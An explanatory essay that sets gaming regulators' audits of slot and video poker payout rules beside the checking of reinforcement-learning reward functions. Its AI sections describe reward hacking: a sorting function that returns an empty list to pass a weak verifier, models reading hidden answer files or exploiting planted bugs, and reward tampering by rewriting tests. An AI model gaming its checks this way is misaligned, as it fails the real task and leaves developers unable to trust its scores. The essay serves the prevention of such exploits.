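# What gaming regulators' audits of payout structures teach about preventing reward exploitation

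## Payout rules, reward functions and how each is exploited

Gambling regulators decide which slot machines, online games and lotteries the public may play. Before they approve a game, their own laboratory or a private one checks it against technical standards. Much of the testing covers the payout rule, which sets how much a player can win and how often. Skilled players still find approved games they can play at a profit.

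Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar problem. They train many models by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's behaviour and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. A model can learn to score highly without doing the task. Regulators use "gaming" to mean gambling, but AI researchers use it to mean exploiting a rule.

### What a wager returns

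The expected value of a wager is its average result over a very long run of identical wagers. It equals the sum of each possible gain or loss multiplied by its probability. In *Casino Math*, Hannum and Cabot (2005) calculate it for a 5-dollar bet on one number at a roulette wheel with 38 pockets. The player gains 175 dollars with probability 1/38 and loses 5 dollars with probability 37/38, for an average loss of about 26 cents, or 5.26% of the wager. This percentage is the house edge, the share of wagered money that the operator keeps on average. The other 94.74% is the return to player (RTP), the share that the game pays back on average.

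An invented slot game with three outcomes makes the sum easy to follow. Each play costs one credit.

| Outcome | Probability | Credits paid | Probability × credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No win | 0.70 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Small prize | 0.25 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Large prize | 0.05 | 8 | 0.40 |

The last column adds up to 0.90, so the RTP is 90% and the house edge 10%. (The prizes are everything the machine pays out, so the player's own credit needs no separate subtraction.)

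This calculated figure is the theoretical RTP. The actual RTP is measured from real plays, and over a short run it can be very different. About one in 35 players who try the game ten times gets nothing back. After 10,000 plays, the actual RTP will be within roughly 3.6 percentage points of 90% in 95 cases out of 100, and after a million plays, within 0.4. Hannum and Cabot describe a woman who put 100 dollars into a machine advertised as paying back 98%, won nothing, and complained to Nevada's regulator that she should have got 98 dollars back. The regulator explained that the percentage was a long-run average, but she was never satisfied with that explanation.

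Cabot and Hannum treat the house edge as the price of a game. *Gaming Regulation and Mathematics* (Cabot and Hannum, 2002) also separates honesty from fairness. A game is honest if its chance elements are random, and fair if the house keeps no more than a reasonable share. A machine that picks outcomes at random but keeps 90% of every dollar bet is honest but unfair. Regulators check both properties, and some cap the house edge, as Nevada did by requiring a payout of at least 75%.

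The payout rule on a modern machine is software. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Regulation 14* (2026) uses the term "control program" for any code that affects whether a wager wins or loses. The components it lists include a random number generator (RNG), code that maps the generator's numbers to symbols, code that evaluates the symbols, and code that pays the winner. It also lists the code that produces "tilts", error states in which the machine stops play until someone resolves the fault. A mistake in any of these parts can change what players receive even if the printed prize table is correct.

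### Advantage play and cheating

Advantage play is legal play that gives the player a positive expected profit. The Nevada Legislature's *Crimes and Liabilities Concerning Gaming* (2026) defines cheating as altering the "elements of chance, method of selection or criteria" that determine a result or a payment. A blackjack player who counts cards mentally alters none of these, and Hannum and Cabot estimate that counting can give an edge of 0.5% to 1.5%. However, the same Nevada chapter makes it a felony to count cards with a device.

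(Hannum and Cabot use "advantage play" more widely, for some unlawful conduct too. Here it covers legal play only.)

The three-outcome game can show how a player might gain a legal edge. Suppose the large prize grows until someone wins it. Once it reaches 12 credits, the RTP is 0.50 + 0.60, or 110%, and a player who starts playing only then expects to profit. The growing prize is an example of persistent state, meaning anything a game carries over from one wager to the next.

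### How reinforcement learning works

In reinforcement learning, training adjusts a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. A language model's policy is its tendency to produce one piece of text or one command over another in a given situation. The model acts in an environment made up of the task, the tools and files it can use, and the program that scores it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment as having four components: what the model can observe, which actions it can take, how each action changes the next observation, and a reward function, which turns behaviour into a number. In many tasks that number depends on a verifier, the part of the environment that decides whether an attempt succeeded. For coding tasks, the verifier is often a set of software tests.

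Suppose a model makes four attempts at a programming task and only one passes the tests, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. A common procedure, also used in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026), subtracts the group's average, 0.25, from each reward. The passing attempt then counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. Training then makes text like the passing attempt more probable and text like the failures less probable. Over many tasks, the model drifts towards whatever scored well.

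Training raises the expected reward, which is calculated by multiplying each possible attempt's probability under the current policy by its reward and adding the results. The RTP sum has the same form, but the machine in the invented slot game fixes all the probabilities. In training they depend on the policy, which is adjusted to increase the total.

Nothing in the reinforcement learning loop represents what the developer intended. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois list the ability to discover strategies unknown to its teachers as an advantage of reinforcement learning, but the same search also produces unwelcome strategies.

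### Scoring well without doing the task

Researchers call the unwelcome kind specification gaming. DeepMind (2020) defined it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, and gave the example of a student who copies homework to get the right answers. When it happens in training, it is usually called reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* opens with a much-cited case, in which a boat in a racing game spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course.

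A coding example needs only two lines. The task is to write a function that sorts a list of numbers from smallest to largest. The verifier runs the function on several lists and checks that no number in the output is smaller than the one before it. This program passes every time:

```
def sort_numbers(numbers):
    return []
```

The verifier checked whether any numbers were out of order but not whether the original numbers were still there, so an empty list would pass.

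Comparing each output with a reference solution, a known correct answer, is the obvious repair, and it catches the empty list. But if the verifier always uses the same three lists, a program can pass by storing three answers and looking them up, without sorting anything. Each repair narrows the gap between "passes the tests" and "sorts numbers", but deciding when it has closed takes some thought. Some of the main benchmarks have such gaps too. Roth and colleagues cite work in which exploits alone earned near-perfect scores on them.

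Roth and colleagues also measured how readily models exploit such an opening. They gave language models text games and a simulated file system with planted weaknesses. In some games a hidden file held the answer, and in others the source code contained an exploitable bug. On average, the twelve models tested read the hidden answer in 12.7% of runs and exploited the bug in 34.8%. In separate experiments, five models generally exploited weaknesses more often in harder games, and an explicit ban reduced exploitation but did not end it. The models were not being trained during the games, so the figures describe tendencies they already had.

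*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) observes that most known cases of reward exploitation were noticed after training or deployment. By contrast, a laboratory tests a casino game before the public plays it.

### Earlier comparisons

No published work appears to set gaming certification beside the auditing of reward functions. A few come near.

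Liu and colleagues argue that "societal regulations are structurally similar to reward functions", since both state measurable outcomes and leave part of the purpose unwritten. To test this, they rebuilt 32 real regulations as simulated environments, left out the amendments that had later closed known loopholes, and trained a language model to maximise its score, without asking it to look for loopholes. Its strategies matched 61% of the missing amendments, but the same model before training had already matched 54% with an equal number of tries. On 20 fictional rule systems, the untrained model did better than the trained one, with 61% against 52%. Much of the ability to find loopholes was evidently there before the reward training began. The regulations cover fields such as finance, health care and immigration, but the paper does not name gambling among them.

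Reinforcement learning has long taken examples from casinos. Its simplest textbook problem, the "multi-armed bandit", is named after the slot machine, and *Long bet will lose* (2022) applies bandit theory to an antique one. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a fictional "Greedy Casino", which goes back to a story that Bareinboim and colleagues told in 2015, according to *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016). The casino's machines stand in pairs, one blinking and one quiet, and can detect whether a player is drunk. Sober players tend to choose the quiet machine and drunk players the blinking one. The owners set the odds against these habits, so that a sober player who follows the impulse wins 10% of the time and a drunk one 20%. Half the players are drunk, so the average win rate is 15%.

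The law in the story requires the machines to pay out 30% of the time. Inspectors recruit players, assign them to machines at random, and measure exactly 30%, so the casino passes. The same table of odds shows that a player who always went against the impulse would win 45% of the time. One pair of machines therefore yields 15%, 30% or 45% depending on how people choose between them, and the inspectors measured a way of choosing that no ordinary customer follows. The example is meant to teach causal inference and makes no claim about real laboratories, but it illustrates a difficulty that gaming regulators and AI developers share, which is that a return depends on both the rule and the way it is played.

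Gwern, in *Hacking Smartphone ESP Apps*, likens reward hacking to the many ways of rigging a demonstration of extrasensory perception on a phone. The usual model for AI audits in general is financial auditing. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) took parts of its approach from that field because AI auditing for compliance had no agreed practices or standards of its own.

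### The correspondence and its limits

The pairings below are therefore an interpretation, which comes from reading two separate literatures side by side.

| Gambling | Model training | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Payout rule | Reward function | Turns an outcome into a payment or a score |
| Player | Policy | Chooses the actions that lead to the outcome |
| Game | Environment | Sets which actions are possible and what follows from them |
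| RTP | Expected reward | An average over outcomes, weighted by probability |
| Advantage play | Reward gaming | Exploits the rule as it stands |
| Cheating | Reward tampering | Interferes with how the result comes about |
| Test laboratory | Environment auditor | Looks for faults in the rule before others exploit them |

The terms "reward gaming" and "reward tampering" come from *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). In reward gaming, the model exploits a flaw in the reward function, as in the empty list example. In reward tampering, it interferes with the process that computes the reward, for instance by rewriting the tests. These categories only roughly match those in gambling law. A model that reads a hidden answer file doesn't change the scoring, but the closest act in a casino, betting on knowledge of the outcome that other players cannot get, is a crime in Nevada. Developers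 also have little reason to tolerate either kind, since the model has failed at the task in both cases.

The comparison is weakest on money. A casino builds a house edge into its games to profit from players. It loses money when someone beats a game, and an RTP above 100% is a clear sign of trouble. Reward costs a developer nothing to hand out, and the developer wants the model to earn as much of it as it honestly can, so a maximum score may simply mean success. A correct sorting program and the two-line fraud both receive a 1, so developers cannot tell them apart by score. This is why *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises developers to log real measures of the task separately from the training reward.

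Most gamblers never look for an edge, and those who do must risk their own money while they search. A policy, by contrast, can learn to exploit a flaw without intending to. If one attempt in a thousand hits a flaw by chance and scores well, training makes that behavior more likely. A flaw that few gamblers would ever notice might therefore be serious in a training environment.

A test laboratory has a legal role. The Maine Gambling Control Board's *Criteria for Independent Laboratory Certification* (2025) requires it to test equipment, analyse the mathematics and certify compliance with the state's rules. The role also requires independence. Gaming Laboratories International's *GLI Product Certification Scheme* (2026) bars the company, a private test laboratory, from consulting on slot machine design. By contrast, "environment auditor" is only a convenient name for whoever examines a training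 environment for exploitable flaws, and that may well be the team that built it.

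## What a gaming certificate covers and whom it protects

Most of the rules behind a regulator's tests of casino games protect players from the casino. The few that concern players taking money from the casino are mostly about cheating, so passing the tests does not guarantee that nobody can beat the game.

### A floor under the payout

Nevada's central payout rule, in Regulation 14, requires every gaming machine to have a theoretical return of at least 75% of the money wagered. This minimum applies to "each wager available for play on the device". The Nevada Gaming Commission adopted the regulation, and the Nevada Gaming Control Board administers it.

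Because the rule applies to "each wager", it is stricter than a minimum average return. Suppose a machine offers a one-credit bet that returns 70% and a three-credit bet that returns 90% (invented figures). If players put equal amounts of money on the two bets, the machine would return 80% overall. It would still fail, because anyone who made only the one-credit bet would face a 30% house edge. Since February 2026, the same floor has applied to new table games and to variations on existing ones.

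The neighbouring rules have a similar purpose. A machine must display its rules and prizes accurately. It must not change its behaviour in response to the share of wagers it has kept, so it can't lower its payouts after a big win. Gaming Laboratories International (GLI), a private test laboratory, publishes GLI-19, a standard for online games with more rules of this kind. In the draft of version 4.0, GLI (2026) bars games from showing near misses of an advertised top prize more often than the mathematics of the game would produce them. Each advertised top prize must also come up at least once in 100 million games on average, unless the game warns players that the odds are longer.

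Neither Nevada's payout rule nor the matching one in the GLI draft, which also uses 75%, sets a maximum. The three-outcome slot game described earlier, whose RTP rose to 110% once its large prize had grown to 12 credits, would clear the floor by 35 percentage points. Nevada even requires some prizes to grow. Where casinos share a linked jackpot that rises with play, it must rise by at least 0.1% of the money wagered. (Regulation 14 does have a separate category, "promotional devices", for machines that pay back at least the wager on every single play. A machine that pays back more than the wager only on average falls outside it.)

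For games with jackpots, the GLI draft applies the minimum required return with the jackpot at its lowest value. That assumption is right for protecting someone who starts playing just after another player has won the jackpot. But advantage players start when the jackpot is high, and a calculation at the lowest value doesn't show the game's return at that point. The draft also has the laboratory report a game's maximum return as well as its minimum, so a regulator may see a figure above 100%, but no limit applies to it.

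This makes the payout floor a poor model for preventing reward hacking. Its nearest equivalent in training is a check that good work earns a good score, for instance that the reference solution passes the verifier. Developers need that check, since a verifier that rejects correct programs trains a model badly. But it would not have caught the two-line sorting program that returned an empty list. Catching that program requires a limit on what bad work can earn, and the payout rules contain nothing of the sort. (The parallel is an interpretation. None of the gaming documents discusses reward functions.)

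### Honesty, fairness and price

The floor deals with fairness, which Cabot and Hannum distinguish from honesty. Honesty requires random outcomes, by which they mean outcomes that follow the stated probabilities over the long run and that nobody can predict individually. The outcomes need not be equally likely. In their example, a weighted coin lands heads 30% of the time, and a bet on heads pays 2 to 1. The player's average result on a one-unit bet is 0.30 × 2 − 0.70 × 1 = −0.10, so the house has a 10% edge. The game is honest as long as the tosses are unpredictable, but it may still be unfair if a 10% edge is too high.

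The two properties also require different evidence. If a roulette wheel's outcomes are random, its house edge follows with certainty from probability theory. But a tester can only use statistics to judge whether the outcomes are random, with some level of confidence, commonly 95% or 99%.

A casino can lose money to skilled players even when a game is honest and fair, as it does to card counters in blackjack. Most players do far worse than card counters. Cabot and Hannum estimate that the typical player does about 1.5 percentage points worse than someone who follows the standard best strategy on every hand. They ask, but do not answer, whether a regulator who limits the house edge should have the most skilled or the least skilled players in mind.

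One argument for a minimum payout percentage is that players cannot work out the price of a slot machine by looking at it, because the number of stops on each reel is programmed. A government may also want to limit what people lose, or to stop a casino with a local monopoly from charging whatever it likes. However, Cabot and Hannum doubt that a percentage measures price well, and would rather regulate the price per hour. At 325 plays an hour, a machine that returns 80% costs a player $3.25 an hour if each play is a single nickel, and $195 an hour if each play is three one-dollar coins.

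Quarter slots in Nevada returned about 95% of wagers in late 2001, some 20 points more than the law required, so the legal minimum wasn't what kept payouts high on most machines either.

A ceiling on payout would set a legal minimum price for gambling. Cabot and Hannum give the example of a hypothetical law against machines that return more than 95%, which would force casinos to charge at least five cents for every dollar played. They argue that such a law is "rarely, if ever, justified" because it would let casinos fix prices and would shield established firms from cheaper competitors. Players who could travel cheaply would gamble where the odds were better. The article reports minimum payouts of 80% in Mississippi and Colorado at the time, but its discussion of minimum prices names no jurisdiction that had set one. GLI's draft lets each regulator choose its own percentages, so a ceiling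 could exist somewhere without appearing in the general standard.

This argument is about competition, so it has much less force against a ceiling of exactly 100%. Few casinos would knowingly compete by offering a machine that loses money on average. Such a ceiling would mainly catch mistakes, and Cabot and Hannum count too small a house edge among the possible results of bad mathematics. How many mistakes it caught would depend on how the calculation assumed people would play.

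### Rules aimed at players

One clause in the GLI-19 draft comes close to banning exploitable games. It prohibits "hidden functions that can be leveraged by a player" to get around the rules of play or the design's intended behaviour. It exempts "discovery features", which the designer included on purpose but which may be undocumented or unknown to the player.

Many cases therefore depend on what the designer intended. A programming fault that let an observant player collect some prizes twice would break the rule, but a secret bonus round that the designer planned would not, even if only a few players ever learned of it. The clause doesn't seem to cover a jackpot that grows in full view, however profitable it becomes, because the jackpot isn't hidden. Like DeepMind's definition of specification gaming, the clause compares what happens with what someone intended, but it covers only hidden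 openings.

Compliance is also hard to prove. A laboratory can confirm that the documented features work as described, but confirming that a game has no undocumented features is much harder. Under the draft, the laboratory normally receives the source code and the means to verify that it compiles into exactly the software submitted. This helps, but a laboratory can read the code and still miss something a player could do with it. The draft also acknowledges that a laboratory might be unable to test every configurable feature of a system before the operator has chosen the final settings. The laboratory must learn those settings so that it can build an equivalent test environment.

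Some openings for exploitation are outside the laboratory's job. In its summary of the changes, GLI (2026) separates technical requirements, which a laboratory can certify, from internal controls, such as the operator's staff procedures and fraud handling, which an auditor can review. A game could pass every laboratory test and still lose money because of how a casino runs it.

The hidden-functions clause is also still part of a draft, which GLI issued for public comment on July 7, 2026. The latest final version appears to be 3.0 (GLI, 2020). Even a final version would bind only operators and suppliers whose regulators had adopted it.

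Nevada's own technical rules deal more directly with cheats. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2026) require machines to resist forced entry and to minimise physical tricks such as feeding in false coins. Attempted cheating can trigger a tilt (an error state), as can an internal fault, and a machine that pays out an extra coin must stop until an attendant clears the error. These rules took effect in March 2026. Marquez (2026) reported in *Nevada regulators confirm sweeping revisions to technical standards will take effect next month* that revisions to other parts of the standards take effect on December 13.

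Regulation 14 also lets the Board's chair orally approve an emergency change needed to prevent cheating or a malfunction. The manufacturer then has 15 days to submit a written request. For such a change, the chair can waive the minimum standards, including the payout floor. A player who profits legally from a machine that works as designed is neither cheating nor causing a malfunction, so it is not clear that a manufacturer could use the emergency procedure to stop that player.

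### How Nevada approves a machine

The Nevada Gaming Control Board evaluates machines, and the Nevada Gaming Commission adopts the regulations and decides some applications. Only a licensed manufacturer may apply for approval of a new machine. Until recently, the regulation listed what an application had to contain, including a full description of how the machine works, in technical and lay language, signed under penalty of perjury. The Board's *Proposed Amendments to Nevada Gaming Commission Regulation 14* (2025) struck out that list, and the current regulation leaves the contents to forms that the chair prescribes.

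The Board's own laboratory then evaluates the device. It may call for up to two working models, take them apart and destroy components, all at the manufacturer's expense. Private laboratories now do much of the testing, however. According to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra, under guidelines in force since July 2024 the Board relies on their results "to the fullest extent possible", and its own evaluation may include a physical inspection or a field test.

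In its report, a private laboratory must declare under penalty of perjury that, to the best of its knowledge, the product meets Nevada's requirements. It must also attest that the source code it reviewed produced software materially identical to the version it tested, and record digital fingerprints of the installed files so that anyone can later check whether a machine is running the same program. The report must also describe any problems found and how they were resolved, any departures from the usual test methods, and any modifications the manufacturer failed to mention.

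The chair may then allow or require a field test, in which the public plays the machine in a licensed casino for up to 180 days, with a possible extension of 90 days. A newer alternative for innovative products, called New Innovation Beta, lasts up to 270 days, and the casino must tell customers that the machine is not yet final. The manufacturer may not modify the machine during either test without the chair's written approval.

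Casinos, manufacturers and their agents may not play the machine during the field test. This sensible rule helps keep insiders from profiting from what they know or distorting the results. But it also excludes the people who understand the game best, so the test mostly measures how the machine performs with ordinary customers. A skilled outsider might find an edge, but the regulation doesn't require anyone to look for one. The fictional Greedy Casino inspection had a similar limitation, since it measured the machines accurately under one way of choosing but missed what another would have earned. A developer checking a training environment has good reason to let the people who built it attack it, since they aren't playing for anyone's money.

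After the evaluation, the Board's laboratory writes a report explaining how the machine operates, without taking a position on whether to approve it. The manufacturer has 15 business days to return the report, either certifying under penalty of perjury that it believes the explanation is accurate, or correcting any errors and certifying the new version. Depending on the manufacturer's response, the chair can order further evaluation and up to 60 more days of field testing.

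The threat of perjury gives a manufacturer a strong reason not to conceal a function it knows about, but it gives much less protection against faults that nobody has noticed. A manufacturer can truthfully certify what its engineers believe the machine does and still be wrong about what the machine will do when someone plays it in an unusual way.

The Commission used to make the final decision, on the Board's recommendation. Under a state law passed in 2025, the chair can now approve or reject a new machine alone, or send the application to the Board and Commission as before. The machine must meet all applicable standards except any the chair has waived, and the decision must also consider the state's public policy.

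The regulation adds that approval "does not constitute certification of the device's safety". This probably refers to injuries, not lost money, because the technical standards use "safety" for physical, mechanical, electrical and fire hazards. The content of those standards is better evidence than this sentence that approval does not guarantee a machine against exploits, since approval mostly certifies compliance with them.

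### Who runs the laboratories and who pays them

A private laboratory must register with the Board before it can certify products for Nevada, and so must the people and companies that own or control it. It must register separately for each kind of product, such as slot machines or online gaming systems. It has to show that it is honest and technically competent, and for most categories it needs accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for testing laboratories.

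The manufacturer or casino operator being examined pays for the tests and negotiates the fee directly with the laboratory. A laboratory known for finding awkward problems could therefore lose business to a more lenient one, and the regulation contains a long list of measures that work against this incentive.

The first group concerns outside interests. The laboratory and its staff, managers and owners may not have a financial interest in any manufacturer, distributor or operator, including firms that do no business in Nevada. They also may not help design or program games. Someone who joins a laboratory from a manufacturer must wait a year before inspecting any product they worked on for that manufacturer. The laboratory may do other consulting, provided it does not "directly or indirectly indicate, suggest, or imply" how to design a product. On a strict reading, a laboratory can tell a manufacturer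 that a bonus feature is exploitable but cannot advise how to redesign it.

The Board also supervises the testing. It must approve a laboratory's test methods and documents before the laboratory uses them. The laboratory's own employees must carry out the tests unless the chair permits otherwise. Board officials may enter the laboratory's premises at any time, and they periodically review its results on site. A laboratory must report any attempt to influence it improperly, and it must notify the Board immediately if it learns of a material problem with a product it has already certified. The chair can revoke the registration of a laboratory that breaks the rules.

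These measures make it risky for a laboratory to skip a required test or to certify a machine that it knows to be non-compliant. They give it less reason to look for problems that the standards don't mention. A tester who follows the approved checklist has met the main obligation, and the customer has little reason to pay for more. A laboratory can test beyond a Board-approved checklist, and its report must describe any such testing, but the regulation doesn't require it to look for profitable ways to play.

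Some laboratories may still try to beat a machine before the state approves it. The public can learn that a machine was approved, but outsiders cannot easily find out whether anyone tried to beat it, because laboratories must keep all information from the Nevada certification process confidential.

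## Calculating the return under a chosen way of playing

A laboratory needs a game's theoretical RTP before it can check the game against a payout floor. If players make no decisions after placing a bet, the rules alone determine that figure. Otherwise it also depends on how people play, so someone has to choose which way of playing to use in the calculation.

### From the probability sheet to a percentage

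The calculation usually starts from the manufacturer's PAR sheet (usually taken to stand for "probability accounting report"), which lists the symbols on each reel, the prize for each winning combination, how often each combination should come up, and the resulting RTP. Manufacturers generally keep these sheets confidential. A laboratory has to check the arithmetic and confirm that the software contains the same reels and prizes, because a correct sheet could describe a different program.

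For a simple machine, the laboratory can go through every outcome. Suppose a machine has three reels with 32 equally likely stops each, which makes 32 × 32 × 32 = 32,768 combinations. If the symbol "7" occupies two stops on the first reel, three on the second and one on the third, three sevens can come up in 2 × 3 × 1 = 6 ways. A prize of 1,000 credits on a one-credit bet then contributes 6 × 1,000 / 32,768 = 0.183 credits, or 18.3 percentage points of RTP. The machine's RTP is the sum of the contributions from all its prizes.

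This method, full enumeration, is exact as long as the outcomes are random. For games too hard to analyse this way, Cabot and Hannum suggest simulation, in which a program plays the game many times with random numbers and averages the payouts. They class simulation as statistical evidence because the program plays only a sample of the possible games.

The sampling error can be large when a game has rare, big prizes. In the video poker game Jacks or Better, a player who plays well gets a royal flush about once in 40,000 hands, and the prize of 800 times the bet contributes about two percentage points of the return. A simulation of a million hands will contain about 25 royal flushes, give or take ten. Mostly because of this variation, the simulation's estimate of the RTP has a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points at 95% confidence. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number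 of hands, so reducing it to 0.09 percentage points takes 100 million hands.

Errors of this size matter when the house edge is small. Cabot and Hannum give the example of the banker bet in baccarat, on which casinos usually charge winners a 5% commission. The house edge is 1.06% at that rate, 0.60% at 4% and 0.14% at 3%, and at 2% the player has the advantage. Simulating a million hands at the 3% commission would leave a margin of error of about 0.18 percentage points, too large to establish who has the edge.

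Simulation has a second source of error in games where the player makes decisions. The program has to follow a strategy, and it estimates the return of that strategy only. Simulating more hands reduces the sampling error, but if the strategy is poor, the result is only a more precise estimate of a poor player's return.

### Enumerating the player's choices

Video poker shows how a calculation can include a player's decisions. In Jacks or Better, the machine deals five cards, the player chooses which to hold, and the machine replaces the rest. The final hand pays according to a posted table, which ranges from returning the bet for a pair of jacks to paying 800 times the bet for a royal flush. The full-pay version is called "9/6" because it pays nine times the bet for a full house and six times for a flush.

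*Optimal conditional expectation at the video poker game Jacks or Better* (Ethier, Kim and Lee, 2016) works out the best play for every possible deal. There are 2,598,960 first hands and 32 ways to play each, because the player can hold or discard each of the five cards. A program averages the payout for each way over every possible draw, then picks the way with the highest average.

One of their hands shows why players go wrong. Suppose the deal is the 8, 10, jack, queen and king of one suit. This is already a flush, worth six times the bet. A player who discards the 8 draws one card from the remaining 47:

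| Card drawn | Number of cards | Payout | Cards × payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ace of the suit (royal flush) | 1 | 800 | 800 |
| 9 of the suit (straight flush) | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Any other card of the suit (flush) | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| Ace or 9 of another suit (straight) | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| Jack, queen or king (high pair) | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Anything else | 24 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 919, and 919 / 47 is about 19.6, more than three times the value of the flush. Discarding the 8 is therefore correct, even though 39 of the 47 cards leave the player worse off than keeping the flush would.

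Across the 32 choices of which cards to hold, each first hand leads to 2,598,960 final hands, so checking every deal separately would take nearly seven trillion evaluations. Ethier and colleagues reduced the work by treating hands that differ only by a swap of suits as the same, which left 134,459 kinds of hand. Their program still took three to 12 hours. They cite a later program that precomputes the draw probabilities and reportedly finishes in three seconds. The calculated return is exactly 1,653,526,326,983 / 1,661,102,543,100, or 99.5439%. It assumes the maximum bet, which players typically need to make to qualify for the full royal flush prize.

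Anyone can repeat this calculation without the PAR sheet. Nevada requires a machine that imitates a live card game to give each card the same probability as in the live game or disclose the difference, and GLI's draft standard for online games has a similar rule. The pay table is on display, so an outsider has all the information the calculation needs, unlike with an ordinary slot machine.

Even so, the exactly optimal strategy did not appear until 1996, as a one-page table. Some writers before then had recommended a slightly worse strategy because it was easier to follow. The game dates from about 1979, and according to Ethier and colleagues, the first published analyses relied on simulation or approximation.

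Other ways of playing produce very different returns. A player who always keeps the first five cards gets back only 33.7%, which follows from counting the winning hands among the 2,598,960 possible deals and applying the pay table. A player who always discards all five gets the same return, since the second five cards are as random as the first. A player who deliberately discards winning cards can do worse. The pay table and the deck are the same in every case, so the RTP of Jacks or Better is defined only for a specified way of playing.

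### Which player the rules assume

Cabot and Hannum left open whether a regulator should have the most or the least skilled player in mind, and the rules differ. Under the GLI-19 draft, a game that skill or strategy can affect must reach the 75% floor under an optimal method of play, meaning the one with the greatest RTP "over a period of continuous play". Jacks or Better passes, at 99.5%. The player who gets back 33.7% has no complaint under this rule, because it guarantees only that some way of playing returns at least 75%.

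Missouri took the opposite approach. The Missouri Code of State Regulations' *Minimum Standards for Electronic Gaming Devices* (2024) required a return of at least 80%, "even when the skill of the player provides the lowest possible return" from the skill portion of the game. Read literally, this would rule out ordinary video poker, so the state's gaming commission may define the "skill portion" more narrowly. The rule makes most sense for a slot machine with a bonus round that tests dexterity or knowledge. It protects a customer who is bad at the bonus round and may not realise that skill matters.

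This protection can let skilled players beat the machine. Suppose a machine's ordinary spins return 70% and its bonus round adds 2 percentage points for the worst player and 20 for the best. It passes GLI's test, which uses the best player's 90%, but fails Missouri's, which uses the worst player's 72%. The manufacturer could fix this by raising the return on ordinary spins to 78%, so that the worst player gets 80% and the best gets 98%. But if the bonus round were worth 30 points more to the best player than to the worst, a machine that gave the worst player 80% would have to give the best player 110%. If skill is worth more than 20 points, the best player can beat any machine that meets Missouri's floor, so a manufacturer that wants to avoid this must make skill matter less.

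The two floors also differ in what a laboratory has to prove:

| Test | Condition | What proves it |
|---|---|---|
| GLI draft's floor | The best player gets at least 75% | One strategy that returns 75% |
| Missouri's floor | The worst player gets at least 80% | A lower bound on every strategy |
| A ceiling against advantage play | The best player gets at most 100% | An upper bound on every strategy |

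None of these rules includes the third condition. Under the GLI draft, a laboratory could simulate a mediocre strategy, find a return well above 75%, and correctly conclude that the game passes, because the best strategy must return at least as much. The same simulation would not show that the game is unbeatable. Even a true optimum under "continuous play" leaves out a player who plays only when a jackpot has grown large.

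The GLI draft also assumes different players for different figures. If a game displays its RTP, the figure must reflect either a method of play advertised in the rules, for instance through an advice feature, or an optimal method that a player could derive from the rules. The displayed figure would therefore omit any edge that depends on something the rules leave out. For the odds of winning an advertised top prize, the draft assumes someone who plays to win that prize as often as possible. In Jacks or Better, such a player would break up a full house to chase a royal flush, which is very poor play by the standard of the payout floor. The regulator may also choose another way of calculating the return.

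### How Nevada dropped its assumption

Nevada used to have the same standard as the GLI draft. In 2002, Cabot and Hannum quoted a sentence from Regulation 14 that required games of skill to reach 75% with "a method of play that will provide the greatest return to the player". The sentence still appeared in the Nevada Gaming Commission's *Proposed Amendments to Regulations 14* (2011) that December, but it was missing from the existing text reproduced in a Nevada Gaming Control Board draft of October 2016. The regulation's history lists only one amendment to that section between those dates, in September 2015.

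Until 2015, gaming machines in Nevada had to determine their outcomes by random selection. The Nevada Gaming Commission's *Proposed Amendments to Regulation 14* (2015), which followed a state law passed that year, allowed chance, skill or a mixture of the two. Their statement of purpose does not explain the removal of the sentence about the greatest return. One plausible reason is that a minimum return under perfect play means little in a game of pure skill, where a perfect player might win every time.

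The same amendment removed a waiver based on yet another assumed player, one who spread their play evenly over every available bet. The Board's chair could previously excuse a machine from the 75% floor on individual bets if it returned 75% "when all wagers are played equally". The machine described earlier, with one bet returning 70% and another 90%, could have qualified.

The August 2026 text still requires a "mathematically demonstrable percentage" of at least 75% for each wager, but it doesn't specify how the player is supposed to play. The Board may settle that question when it approves the laboratories' test methods. Regulation 14 does require a machine to state prominently that skill affects the outcome, as the Nevada statute *NRS 463.15997* calls for. This warning helps a customer decide whether to play but does not guarantee any particular return to someone who plays badly.

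### Profiting from a game that experts can beat

In another video poker game, Deuces Wild, all four twos are wild cards. With optimal play, the full-pay version returns about 100.8%, so an expert has an edge of about 0.8% over the casino. The game therefore meets a 75% minimum under the greatest-return standard. The expert's edge comes from the posted prizes and an ordinary deck, not from a software error.

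A casino can still make money on the game because most players make mistakes. Mistakes are hard to avoid, and Ethier and colleagues note that one manual listing the correct play for every hand of Deuces Wild runs to 357 pages. Suppose that errors lower ordinary players' return by three percentage points, to 97.8% (an invented figure). If experts place a tenth of the bets by value, the casino keeps 2.2% of the other nine-tenths and loses 0.8% on the experts' share, so its overall profit is 1.9% of all bets. It would lose money only if experts placed more than about 73% of the bets.

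The game also pays experts poorly. At 600 hands an hour and $1.25 a hand, an expert bets $750 an hour and earns an average of $6, with long losing stretches between the big prizes. If too many experts play anyway, the casino can switch to a less generous pay table. In Jacks or Better, paying 8 and 5 instead of 9 and 6 for a full house and a flush lowers the player's return by a little over two percentage points. Nevada also lets machines choose which games to offer based on a player's skill, so a casino could apparently keep its most generous games away from its best players.

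This complicates the case for a legal ceiling of 100%. A ceiling on the return under optimal play would have banned full-pay Deuces Wild, which can be profitable for a casino and a good deal for customers who study it. A ceiling on the average player's return would have allowed it, along with any game whose flaw only a few people had found. A ceiling on the average return may still be good enough for a casino, since its losses depend on how many people exploit the flaw and how much they bet.

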